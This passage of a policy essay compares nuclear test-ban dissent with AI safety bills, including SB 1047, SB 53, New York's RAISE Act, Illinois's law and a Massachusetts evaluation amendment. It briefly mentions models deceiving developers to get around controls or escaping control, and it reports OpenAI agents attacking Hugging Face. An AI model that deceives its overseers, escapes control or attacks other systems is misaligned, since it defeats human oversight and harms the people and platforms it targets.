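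Faculty members tried again in 1986, when Fulco and his colleague Walter Kohn wrote to the university's president, David Gardner, with the signatures of 48 physicists from all the general campuses. They asked the laboratories to plan a design and testing programme that would bring testing to a timely end, and meanwhile to carry out only the tests that programme required. About 200 similar letters came from Berkeley. The advisory committee's 1987 report sided with the laboratories, and Fulco and Kohn rejected most of it. In November 1988 Gardner announced three new liaison officers to monitor the laboratories' budgets, safety and research. By then the freeze campaign had merged into another organisation.

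Glenn Seaborg, who had chaired the Atomic Energy Commission in the 1960s, agreed with the professors that laboratory scientists had lobbied improperly against arms control. But he thought military or industrial managers would never have let dissenters speak so freely. If the university had given up the laboratories, as some professors wanted, dissenters might have lost that freedom. Woodruff might have replied that university management had done little to protect him, since Gardner had refused to meet him.

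### How the administration absorbed the pressure

The freeze campaign had a large and steady majority of the public behind it, which most restraint campaigns lack, but it still did not win a freeze. Smith's finding that united business loses when the public opposes it concerns laws that Congress can pass, but a freeze required a president willing to negotiate one and a Soviet government willing to sign it.

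Jeffrey Knopf took part in the freeze campaign as a student and later studied its effects. His *Activism and the Prevention of Nuclear War* (2018) concludes that protest can put arms control on a government's agenda but has little influence on the details once serious negotiations begin. Reagan's officials had wanted to delay negotiating with the Soviet Union until they had modernised the American arsenal. Under pressure from the freeze, they began talks earlier than they had intended and hurried to prepare their own proposals.

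American protesters should share the credit for the talks. In May 1981, after a visit from the West German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, Reagan promised to pursue negotiations over missiles in Europe, according to the History News Network. The freeze movement was still small then, and Reagan was mainly worried about opinion in Western Europe.

In *How to Save the World*, David Meyer argues that people mobilise against nuclear weapons when experts and politicians disagree over policy and the losing side appeals to the public. He had also found that people lose interest when a president seems to share their aims. In April 1982 Reagan began saying that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", and he told protesters that he was with them. He could also point to arms talks as evidence. *Negotiating Primacy* (2025) argues that, after the backlash against the arms build-up, his officials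 redefined the experts' term "strategic stability", the idea that neither side should be tempted to strike first, to justify their own policies. The campaign's simple demand became harder to rally people around, press coverage fell sharply after 1983, and military spending kept rising.

Wittner thinks the movement achieved much more than this. He argues that it pushed Reagan towards disarmament and influenced Mikhail Gorbachev, and that the two countries had stopped testing and deploying new weapons by the early 1990s. Others credit the American build-up, though Wittner notes in *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament* that Gorbachev and two of his senior officials denied that it had intimidated them. Knopf's more modest claim is easier to defend, because it is hard to explain Reagan's change of tone in the spring of 1982 without the freeze campaign. The end of the Cold War would probably have brought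 large cuts anyway.

On any of these accounts, the split that helped the freeze was between politicians and policy experts over whether to negotiate, not within the weapons industry. The dissenting physicists helped in smaller ways. Garwin and Feiveson could show worried voters that a freeze was not foolish. DeWitt gave reporters and congressional staff a first-hand account of the laboratories' interests, and Woodruff's story eventually embarrassed the missile defence programme. But none of them could promise that an institution would cooperate. A director who accepted a freeze could have offered Congress a plan for living with it, while DeWitt could only say he believed his colleagues were clever enough to make one.

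Dissenters had more success once someone in power wanted to hear them. In May 1993 Hazel O'Leary, Clinton's energy secretary, called the laboratory directors to Washington to argue for the 15 tests that Congress still allowed. She also invited Kidder, Frank von Hippel and Sidney Drell to argue against them. Gusterson interviewed ten people who attended and describes the meeting in the Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works If You Can't Test It?* Their accounts differ, but they all said it went badly for the directors. On the second afternoon one director volunteered that the laboratories could keep the stockpile reliable without tests if they got the same resources as before.

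## Bargaining over California's SB 1047

In 2024, campaigners for California's SB 1047 had an advantage over the nuclear freeze campaign because Anthropic, a frontier developer that would have had to obey the law, told legislators what it could accept. None of the physicists who backed the freeze could promise that an institution would cooperate with one. Anthropic asked for fifteen changes to the bill and got all or part of eleven. The legislature passed the amended bill by wide margins, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

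Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, had introduced the bill in February. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the bill's sponsors as the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. In California, sponsors are the outside groups that propose a bill and lobby for it, so the campaigners had a direct say in the text.

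### What the bill required

The final version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a computing cost above $100 million. It also covered anyone who fine-tuned such a model (trained it further on new data) with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations at a cost above $10 million.

The bill aimed to prevent "critical harms", which included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that killed many people or did at least $500 million of damage. They also included equally serious damage by a model acting with little human supervision, if the same acts by a person would have been a crime. Other harms of comparable severity also counted, but not harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

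Before training a covered model, a developer had to secure it against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down promptly, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to explain how the developer would test for critical harms and when it would order a shutdown. The developer had to follow the protocol and publish a copy without trade secrets or dangerous details. Before releasing the model, it had to run the tests, keep records of them, and take reasonable care to add safeguards. It could not release the model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained.

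Under the bill, an outside auditor would check compliance every year from 2026. A senior executive would have to sign an annual statement, and the company would have 72 hours to report a safety incident, such as the theft of a model, to the attorney general.

The attorney general could sue over violations and seek damages and injunctions. If a violation caused death, injury, damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or 30 per cent for a repeat violation. For a model just above the threshold, those maximums were about $10 million and $30 million.

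The bill let employees take their concerns to the attorney general or the state's labour commissioner, and barred the developer from stopping them or punishing them for it. Employees were protected even if the company had broken no law, as long as they had reasonable cause to believe that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The bill also required the developer to run an anonymous internal channel for complaints.

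Leading developers had already promised some of what the bill required. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, the blogger thezvi described the requirements as mostly having a policy, telling the state what it was and following it. That is a fair summary of the protocol requirements, but the bill also banned releasing unreasonably dangerous models and let the state sue developers, which gave companies much more to worry about.

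### Where the developers stood

At the start of the summer, the large developers looked fairly united against the bill. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which was campaigning against it, told Wiener that nearly every major developer and investor in AI had concerns. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI bill* (2024) reported in August that Google, Meta and Microsoft had all sent letters of opposition. One objection was that the bill would make California an unattractive place to develop AI. Meta, which publishes its models' weights, also objected to being held responsible for what other people did with them.

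Anthropic did not support the bill either. But in a letter of 23 July to Buffy Wicks, who chaired the Assembly Appropriations Committee, it promised its support if legislators made all the changes it listed (Anthropic 2024). If they made only some, it said it "may or may not" support the result.

Anthropic's main complaint was that the state could punish a company for having the wrong safety measures before anything had gone wrong. Nobody yet knew which measures worked. Anthropic had spent months writing its own safety policy, the first in the industry, and had found many ambiguities as soon as it applied the policy to a product. It expected state officials with no experience of building these models to do worse. It proposed requiring companies to publish a safety protocol and be honest about it, but letting them decide what went in it. If a poor protocol then contributed to a catastrophe,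 the developer would share the liability.

Anthropic argued for liability by contrasting AI models with laptops. If a terrorist uses a laptop to plan an attack, courts do not blame the manufacturer, which could not realistically have prevented it. But a developer can in principle train an AI model to refuse to help, so Anthropic thought developers had a duty to look for catastrophic uses and take reasonable steps to prevent them. Most of the industry did not want to go that far. Complying would have been relatively easy for Anthropic, which already had the kind of protocol it wanted the law to require of everyone.

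On 21 August, after Wiener had amended the bill, Anthropic and OpenAI both sent letters about it. OpenAI (2024) opposed it. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, argued that weapons of mass destruction were a matter of national security, which the federal government had the expertise to handle. He said that states trying to do the same work would compete with the federal government for scarce specialists, and that a patchwork of state laws would slow American companies in their race with China. He thought states should stick to subjects such as deepfakes, bias in hiring, and data centres.

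Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", as Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) reported. He was mostly right, since Kwon objected to who would enforce the safety protocols and hardly discussed what they would contain. Kwon named three bills in Congress that OpenAI supported, which he described as backing the federal AI Safety Institute, widening access to research computing, and funding AI education. None would have put duties like SB 1047's on developers.

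Anthropic (2024) wrote to Newsom that the amended bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. It partly agreed with OpenAI that federal rules might be best in theory, but it thought serious misuse of AI could become possible within one to three years and doubted that Congress would act in time. The two companies disagreed largely because of this forecast about Congress. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the letter but did not ask Newsom to sign the bill.

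Elon Musk, whose company xAI was also training large models, wrote on X on 26 August that California should "probably" pass SB 1047. He described it as a tough call and said he had supported regulating AI for more than twenty years. His support showed that a second developer could accept the bill, but he was an awkward ally for lobbying a Democratic governor because in July he had endorsed Donald Trump for president and announced that he was moving the headquarters of two of his companies from California to Texas.

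### What Anthropic asked for and got

The Appropriations Committee passed the bill on 15 August on condition that Wiener amend it. Anthropic had requested changes to the 3 July text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). The table compares those requests with the final version.

| Requested | Granted | Refused |
|---|---|---|
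| Before any harm, act only against missing or ignored protocols, false statements and imminent catastrophes | Civil penalties only after harm or during an imminent threat | Limits on injunctions, which the attorney general could seek over any violation |
| Make the quality of a protocol count in judging whether a developer took reasonable care | All of it | Nothing |
| Abolish the planned Frontier Model Division | The division went | An existing agency took over its main powers |
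| Drop a rule making developers and cloud companies publish uniform prices | All of it | Nothing |
| Drop identity checks on large cloud customers | Nothing | The checks stayed |
| Limit whistleblower protection to false statements and breaches of the protocol | Nothing | Protection still covered any unreasonable risk of critical harm |
| Take contractors out of the whistleblower rules | Contractors no longer needed their own complaints channel | Contractors' workers kept their protection |
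| Stop demanding exact, repeatable tests before training | Developers could record the tests before release instead | Outsiders still had to be able to repeat them |
| Make clear that outsiders could test a model before its developer had assessed it | All of it | Nothing |
| Remove perjury and other criminal penalties | All of it | Nothing |
| Exclude US military and intelligence operations, and delete the catch-all category of harm | Nothing | Both; the only exception was for conflicts with federal contracts |
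| Let developers publish an edited protocol instead of filing documents with a regulator | Publication with redactions | The attorney general could demand the full version |
| Treat a fine-tuned model as new only above $10 million or 10 per cent of the original's cost, whichever was greater | The $10 million threshold | The 10 per cent alternative |
| Replace deletion of a model, as a court's remedy, with secure storage | The bill no longer mentioned deletion | It did not mention secure storage either |
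| Allow 15 days to report a safety incident | Nothing | The limit stayed at 72 hours |

Anthropic described the result as halfway between the old bill and the one it wanted, which seems about right. Some of the refused changes mattered more than they appear to. For example, a company that spent $50 million adapting a billion-dollar model could have had all of a developer's duties under the final bill, but would have had none under the fine-tuning rule Anthropic wanted.

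The change to the attorney general's powers was less one-sided than either Anthropic or the sponsors suggested. In the July text, the state could seek civil penalties without showing harm, but a court could grant an injunction only if a model had caused harm or posed an imminent threat. The final bill instead required harm or an imminent threat for penalties but not for injunctions. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer for one of the sponsors, explained the change to injunctions by noting that California courts already require a threat of irreparable injury before granting one. Anthropic still regarded the injunction power as "a vector for overreach".

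Others besides Anthropic influenced these changes. Calvin, in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, attributed them to conversations with companies, academics and open-source developers, and many critics had disliked the Frontier Model Division and the perjury clause. In a statement printed in Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024), Wiener said he had addressed the core concerns of "industry leaders" in general. But Anthropic accepted the bill's purpose and had given him a detailed list of requests, much of which he could grant without abandoning the bill.

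### What the campaigners gave up

The sponsors' biggest loss was probably the power to fine a careless company before anyone was hurt. Penalties for a catastrophe are a weak deterrent if the company doubts the catastrophe will happen. They may also be far too small, since 10 per cent of the cost of a training run is little compared with the $500 million of damage the bill used to define a critical harm. A court could also award damages, but the company might not have enough money to pay them.

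They also lost the specialised regulator, the Frontier Model Division, which would have reviewed developers' certificates every year, published anonymised incident reports and summaries of the certificates, and charged fees to cover its costs. The Government Operations Agency, an existing part of the state government, took over updating the computing threshold, safety guidance and rules for auditors. The final bill did not require it to publish incident reports.

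The August amendments also replaced the basic duty in the July bill, which required developers to provide "reasonable assurance" that their models would not pose an unreasonable risk, with a duty to take "reasonable care", the ordinary standard in negligence cases. A developer that had done what a sensible company would do, but could not show that its model was safe, was more likely to meet the new standard. Wiener had weakened this wording before. MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* notes that developers seeking an exemption under the original bill had to "reasonably exclude the possibility" of hazardous capabilities.

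In return, the public would have learned more. Under the July text, companies would have sent their protocols to the regulator, but the final bill required them to publish both the protocols and their auditors' reports. Annual audits would have begun in 2026 instead of 2028, under binding rules, and the state could have penalised auditors who lied. The campaigners kept a bill that would have made companies disclose their precautions and held them liable for disasters, but it gave the state less power to correct bad precautions in advance.

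### What they gained in votes

The concessions didn't visibly win any votes. FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* gives the bill's full voting record:

| Date in 2024 | Vote | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 April | Senate committee | 9 | 0 |
| 23 April | Senate committee | 11 | 0 |
| 16 May | Senate committee | 5 | 0 |
| 21 May | Senate | 32 | 1 |
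| 18 June | Assembly committee | 8 | 0 |
| 2 July | Assembly committee | 9 | 1 |
| 15 August | Assembly Appropriations Committee | 11 | 3 |
| 28 August | Assembly | 48 | 16 |
| 29 August | Senate, on the amended bill | 30 | 9 |

*Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, gives the Assembly vote as 49 to 15. On either count, the bill had several more than the 41 votes it needed. Another fifteen members did not vote, which in California is often a polite way to oppose a colleague's bill.

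The Senate is the best test because it voted both before and after the August amendments. Although the bill had become milder, opposition there rose from one senator to nine, probably because companies and investors had spent the summer lobbying against it. Ghaffary (2024) reports that OpenAI, Andreessen Horowitz and the start-up incubator Y Combinator had registered lobbyists to work on the bill.

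The amendments may still have prevented a worse result. The Appropriations Committee had put the bill on its suspense file, a list from which it can drop costly bills without debate. Removing the proposed state agency made the bill cheaper and less alarming. Nobody knows whether the committee would have passed the July text. But the campaigners could not claim that the concessions had won over the legislature, since most legislators already sided with them.

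SB 1047's 30 votes in the Senate would have been enough to override a veto, but its 48 votes in the Assembly were six short of the required two-thirds majority. In any case, the legislature had not overridden a veto in more than forty years.

### The opposition that remained

Hardly any prominent opponents changed their minds after 15 August. On 22 August the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) asked the governor for a veto, calling the requirements premature. The next day the California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024) told Assembly members that "no amount of fine-tuning" could repair the bill. The Chamber of Progress organised a third group, including NetChoice, the Bay Area Council and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, which called for a veto in *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill* (2024). Such trade groups let companies oppose a bill without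 each having to defend that position in public.

From the New World, a newsletter hostile to the bill, complained that Wiener could have made such basic changes in April. Anthropic made a similar point more politely, saying the bill had attracted so much opposition partly because its supporters had, until very late in the process, underrated the harm that clumsy rules could do. By August many opponents had already committed themselves publicly and would have been embarrassed to change position.

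Opposition from California's own Democrats in Congress was harder for Newsom to ignore. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, wrote to Wiener on 7 August in a letter published by the committee's Democrats. She supported some provisions but warned of a real risk that companies would incorporate elsewhere or not release their models in California. The warning about incorporation was weak, because the bill defined a developer by the model it trained. A company that moved its registered office to Nevada but kept selling to Californians would not obviously have escaped the law.

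A group of representatives wrote to Newsom about the bill on 15 August. Four days later, the House Science Committee Democrats (2024) wrote to the speaker of the Assembly, acknowledging the bill's new flexibility and clarity but still finding "substantial problems" with its design. Nancy Pelosi, the former speaker of the House, also opposed the bill. OpenAI quoted Lofgren and cited Pelosi in its own letter, which helped it present its objection as the view of the governor's party.

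### The veto

In the Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, the governor's main objection was to the thresholds. 

He wrote that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill ignored whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" if a large model performed them.

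The complaint about small models was hard on the campaigners. An earlier version of the bill had covered models that performed as well as the largest ones, however little computing they used. MultiState reports that Wiener removed these models from the bill, and some supporters of regulation warned that this would weaken the law. Start-ups would presumably have fought even harder against a bill that covered small models.

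Newsom's point about settings makes sense for a system that screens job applicants or advises doctors, but less so for the harms SB 1047 addressed, since someone seeking help with a biological weapon could ask an ordinary chatbot. His call for adaptability was more convincing. The state could have updated the computing threshold every year, but the $100 million minimum would have risen only with inflation.

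Newsom rejected OpenAI's main argument. He wrote that California did have a role where national security was involved, and that a California-only approach "may well be warranted" if Congress did not act. He also agreed with Wiener that the state should not wait for a catastrophe.

### Was the split too small?

One explanation for the veto is that the dissenters were heavily outnumbered. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft opposed the bill, as did the main business groups and several of the state's best-known Democrats. Anthropic gave it hedged support in a letter, Musk endorsed it in a post, and employees of AI companies signed a letter backing it. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in AI, also supported the bill, but Fei-Fei Li, an equally prominent Stanford professor, opposed it.

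The legislature passed the bill against much the same opposition, so the number of opponents alone can't explain why it failed. A governor has different worries from a legislator. Newsom began his veto message by noting that California had 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and at a conference on 17 September he had said he feared a "chilling effect", particularly on open-source developers. Anthropic could say that the bill was workable for a company like itself, but it could not speak for other developers.

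Anthropic's letter may have supplied some of Newsom's doubts. Anthropic wrote that strategies for reducing risk were "in a state of rapid evolution", and Newsom wrote that they were "rapidly evolving", though the idea was common enough that he could have got it elsewhere. A company that lists its reservations at length risks having opponents quote them, as opponents of the test ban quoted the laboratory directors' conditions in 1999. A year after its letter, Anthropic was harsher about SB 1047, writing that "prescriptive technical mandates" had plagued it.

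The other explanation is that Newsom vetoed the bill for reasons unrelated to the split. None of his stated reasons concerned the requests that Wiener had refused, such as the 72-hour deadline or the checks on cloud customers. If Wiener had granted all fifteen requests, Anthropic would have been obliged to support the bill, but the governor's objections would have remained.

Newsom's stated reasons may not have been decisive. SB 53, which he signed the following year, also singles out developers by computing power and revenue, so he cannot have found size-based thresholds unacceptable in themselves. More plausibly, he did not want to impose this much liability on an important local industry, over the objections of most of it, through a bill he had not helped design. If so, a bigger split among AI companies could have helped the bill. If OpenAI or Google had said it could accept the bill,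 Newsom would have found it harder to justify a veto as protecting innovation.

### A governor who had not asked for the bill

President Kennedy had negotiated the limited test ban and needed the Senate to approve it. When Norris Bradbury and Harold Brown contradicted Edward Teller in 1963, they helped Kennedy get the votes. Wiener already had the votes in the legislature for SB 1047, but he needed to persuade Governor Newsom not to veto it.

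In return for the safeguards he conceded, Kennedy also got the Joint Chiefs to agree to support the treaty. Wiener made his concessions without any such agreement, and Anthropic had warned him in July that partial changes might not earn its support.

Newsom announced new scientific advisers on the day he vetoed the bill, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), whereas Eisenhower had brought his in before he decided to stop nuclear testing in 1958. Newsom's advisers included Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed the bill. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) records that Newsom then convened a working group to design a framework for regulating frontier models, and Wiener used its recommendations for his next bill.

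## Company support for narrower rules, from SB 53 to Massachusetts

Anthropic gave SB 1047 only hedged support in 2024. In September 2025 it endorsed Scott Wiener's next bill, SB 53, and Governor Newsom signed it three weeks later. SB 53 mainly requires large developers to publish their safety plans and follow them. To get the bill passed, campaigners gave up audits, liability for harm and most of the penalties. Over the next year other states adopted some of the provisions California had dropped. A Massachusetts proposal for regular independent testing then divided the companies again.

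### What SB 53 requires

The enacted text, which GovBuddy's *SB 53* reproduces, covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning by the same company. Most of its duties apply only to "large frontier developers", those that also had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

A large developer has to write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework describes how the company decides whether a model poses a catastrophic risk, what safeguards it then applies, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it uses outside testers. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The harm counts only if the model gave expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack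 or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control.

The law sets no minimum standard for the framework, so a company can comply with the law by publishing a weak one. It can also weaken its framework later if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. But it may not ignore its published framework or make misleading statements about following it.

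A large developer also has to publish a summary of its risk assessments when it releases a new model. It sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from models it uses internally, normally every three months.

All frontier developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The theft of a model counts as an incident only if it leads to death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls can count even if nobody is hurt, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk.

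The new whistleblower protection covers employees whose job is to assess or manage these risks. They can report a serious danger or a violation of the law to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager. Other employees have only California's general protection for people who report illegal conduct.

The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, and only from large developers. A $1 million penalty would be 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for the smallest of these companies.

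### What the campaigners gave up

| | SB 1047, as the legislature passed it | SB 53, as Newsom signed it |
|---|---|---|
| Precautions | Reasonable care, a way to shut the model down, and no release at an unreasonable risk | Publish a framework and follow it |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
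| Largest penalty | 10 per cent of the cost of training computation, or 30 per cent for a repeat violation | $1 million per violation |
| Liability for harm | The attorney general could sue for damages | No new liability |
| Whistleblowers | Employees and contractors' workers | Employees responsible for managing safety risks |
| Cloud companies | Identity checks on large customers | No duties |

For a model that cost $1 billion in computation, the maximum penalty for a first violation fell from $100 million under SB 1047 to $1 million under SB 53. Campaigners did gain a few provisions that SB 1047 lacked, such as the regular summaries on internal use. *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Awaits Newsom's Decision*, from the Office of Senator Scott Wiener, describes the duty to report dangerous deception by AI systems as the first in the world.

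The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists changes that Wiener made to meet opponents' concerns, most of them on 5 September, a week before the final votes. He removed independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and the attorney general's power to change which developers the law covered. He also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million, and took contractors out of the whistleblower rules.

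### Who endorsed it and who kept quiet

Anthropic announced its support for SB 53 on 8 September, three days after those amendments. KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, reported that no other large AI company had endorsed the bill. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told KQED that SB 1047 had contained a good idea but that its tests might have been too rigid and might soon have become outdated. He thought SB 53 could have gone further.

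OpenAI, Google and Meta, which had all written against SB 1047, appear on neither the Assembly committee's list of SB 53's supporters nor its list of opponents. But OpenAI had written to Newsom in August, asking California to treat developers as compliant if they followed comparable federal or European arrangements. SB 53 grants a small part of this request by letting the Office of Emergency Services accept an equally strict federal rule on incident reports in place of California's. KQED's story links to a Politico article on the September amendments whose headline mentions "apparent input from OpenAI, others".

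The trade groups were more openly hostile. The Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed the bill outright. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, to which Google and Meta belong, opposed it unless Wiener made further changes. In a joint letter, they objected to a $1 million penalty for what might be a paperwork error and asked for 60 days to correct violations. They also wanted the law to make clear that developers were not responsible for models that unrelated companies had substantially modified.

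Their best argument was that the law should depend on a model's risk, not its developer's size. They cited the Chinese company DeepSeek as a small developer of powerful models, and quoted a similar warning from the working group that Newsom had set up after his veto. SB 53 does have this gap, but closing it would have revived the complaint that Wiener was burdening start-ups.

### How much the endorsement helped

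Anthropic's endorsement probably made little difference in the legislature. The Assembly committee had already approved an earlier version 10 to 0, and LegiScan's *CA SB53* records a final Senate vote of 29 to 8. Newsom was harder to persuade, and Anthropic could at least show him that one local developer was content with the bill.

Two other things probably helped more. Wiener based SB 53 on a report by Newsom's own working group, so the governor could sign it as the result of a process he had started. The September cuts also gave OpenAI, Google and Meta less reason to lobby for another veto. Campaigners may have gained more from these companies' silence than from Anthropic's support, but it required concessions on audits and penalties.

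### Why a company might want a law that binds it

Anthropic may have had little reason to oppose SB 53 because it was already doing what the bill requires. Amodei told KQED that disclosing safety tests was "something that Anthropic actually already does". That doesn't explain why Anthropic endorsed the bill, though. Wiener's office noted that Meta, Google and OpenAI had made similar voluntary commitments, and none of them endorsed it.

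Anthropic did have something to gain from rules that bound its competitors. It argued in its letter to the Assembly committee that without a law, developers of increasingly powerful models might cut back on safety and disclosure to compete. A company that spends three weeks testing a model loses sales if its rival spends three days. Requiring both to publish what they tested wouldn't stop the rival from rushing, but it would let the rival's customers and the attorney general see that it had rushed.

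A less flattering explanation is what economists call raising rivals' costs. A company can profit from a rule that costs it money if the rule costs its competitors more. Suppose two companies each charge $20 a month for a chatbot that costs them $15 per customer to run. A new rule adds $1 to one company's cost and $3 to the other's. If the second company raises its price to $23 to keep its $5 margin, the first can charge $22 and still be cheaper. Its margin rises to $6, and it probably wins some customers too.

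SB 53 doesn't fit this theory very well. Its costs are mostly fixed, because a company needs about the same staff to write a framework whether it has a million customers or a hundred million. Fixed costs usually favour big companies. A $5 million annual cost would be 1 per cent of revenue for a company earning $500 million and 0.05 per cent for one earning $10 billion. But companies with revenue below $500 million escape the expensive duties, so the law gives a start-up a slight advantage over Anthropic. Google and Meta could easily afford to comply.

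The theory applies better to reputation than to cost. A company that expects to look careful benefits when its competitors have to publish their safety records, particularly if it sells to cautious customers. Nobody has measured this advantage, and it would be hard to separate from the public benefit of the same disclosures.

The remaining explanation is that Anthropic's leaders believe the law will make a catastrophe less likely. Pure opportunism is unlikely, because the company's founders left OpenAI well before AI safety was a popular cause and broke with the main trade groups in 2025. But a company's stated beliefs are a poor guide to its future lobbying. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, notes that OpenAI openly called for the government to license powerful models in 2023. A year later OpenAI opposed SB 1047, even though the bill did not require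 a licence.

The best evidence of a company's conviction would be campaigning for a rule that hurt it more than its competitors, but SB 53 was not such a rule. Anthropic had reasons of both self-interest and belief to support the bill, and outsiders cannot easily tell how much each contributed. Campaigners could use Anthropic's support whatever its motive, but they had no guarantee of keeping it if the company's interests and beliefs diverged.

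### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry, or part of it, shapes regulation to serve its own interests rather than the public's. In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, accused Anthropic of pursuing it by spreading fear, and said the resulting state laws were damaging start-ups.

Amodei had anticipated the charge, telling KQED that Anthropic did not want to stifle competition "or even just be accused of stifling competition", and that he liked SB 53 partly because it distinguished between large and small companies. This is a good reply with regard to start-ups, because a licence that every newcomer needed, as OpenAI had proposed in 2023, would have been much easier to turn into a barrier.

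Critics who favour stricter rules make a stronger version of the charge, that the industry captured SB 53 by weakening it. Wiener removed the audits and most of the penalty to satisfy opponents, and the remaining requirements were close to what the largest companies already did. Those companies could then point to the law when someone proposed a stricter one, as OpenAI later did with Illinois's law.

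However, the campaigners chose the compromise themselves. Encode, Economic Security California Action and the Secure AI Project sponsored SB 53 soon after the governor vetoed a stronger bill. A weak law is more useful to them than another veto, provided the state later tightens it.

### The first year of the law

There is little public evidence on whether companies are complying. The Office of Emergency Services and the attorney general do not have to publish their first summaries of incidents and whistleblower reports until 2027, and the individual reports are exempt from California's public records law.

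In the best-known dispute, The Midas Project, a watchdog group that had supported SB 53, accused OpenAI in February 2026 of releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that the company's own safety framework required. OpenAI said it had complied and that the framework's wording was ambiguous. Such disputes are likely when companies write the rules that the state enforces. Still, a company that breaks its own safety policy now risks a lawsuit as well as embarrassment, which was the main risk before 2026.

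The reporting duty is so narrow that it may not cover a later attack that many people would call a safety incident. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*, summarising a report in The Information, mentions that OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Under SB 53, an attack that injured nobody and did less than $1 billion of damage would count only if the agents had also deceived OpenAI to get around its controls.

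California therefore relies heavily on what developers choose to disclose about themselves. Campaigners in other states have concentrated on getting someone else to check.

### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, before SB 53 was finished. It was tougher than SB 53, as the Assembly committee's comparison shows. Developers had 72 hours to report incidents and faced penalties of up to $10 million, or $30 million for a repeat violation. The Software and Information Industry Association urged lawmakers to withdraw the bill, according to Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues*.

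Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, after lawmakers agreed to bring it closer to California's law. The maximum penalties fell to $1 million and $3 million. New York kept the 72-hour deadline and added an office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. OpenAI and Anthropic expressed support. SB 53 made it easier for New York to pass a law, but it also gave Hochul a milder law to copy.

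Illinois went further than California. Like California's law, the Illinois law applies to developers with more than $500 million in revenue and requires them to publish and follow a safety framework, as CNHI reported while the bill was moving through the legislature. It also requires a yearly audit by an outside organisation to check that the company is following its framework and making the required disclosures. Wiener had dropped audits, which would not have begun until 2030, less than a year before Illinois required them.

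OpenAI and Anthropic both testified for the Illinois bill. Capitol Wolf, which covers the state government, reported that OpenAI wanted to help create a national standard focused on the most capable models and the worst harms. A company that sells the same product in fifty states has an interest in a uniform rule, even if it is slightly stricter. By the time the governor signed the bill in mid-July 2026, the two companies seemed to agree on what a state should require.

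### Independent evaluations in Massachusetts

The agreement lasted about a month. On 23 July the Massachusetts Senate was debating an economic development bill that already included safety frameworks and whistleblower protection. Senator Rush offered an amendment, Massachusetts Senate's *Senate No. 3224* (2026), that would require each large developer to:

- publish a report on the catastrophic risks of its models at least every 180 days;
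- hire an outside organisation once a year to audit whether it was following its framework;
- hire at least one independent evaluator to assess the models themselves at least every 120 days.

An auditor checks whether a company has kept its promises, so a company with a poor framework can pass. Under the amendment, evaluators would judge how dangerous a company's models are, regardless of its framework, and how far those models could automate AI research. They would have access to the company's most capable models and unredacted documents, and the company would have to give reasonable answers to their questions. The evaluators would then publish their findings, including any disagreement with the company's own risk report.

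The Senate passed the bill just after midnight on 24 July, as the Daily Hampshire Gazette's *Senators pad $575 million economic development bill* (2026) reported. Ryan (2026), in *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*, confirms that the bill included the 120-day evaluations, which no other state requires. The state could not use the findings to stop a company from developing a model.

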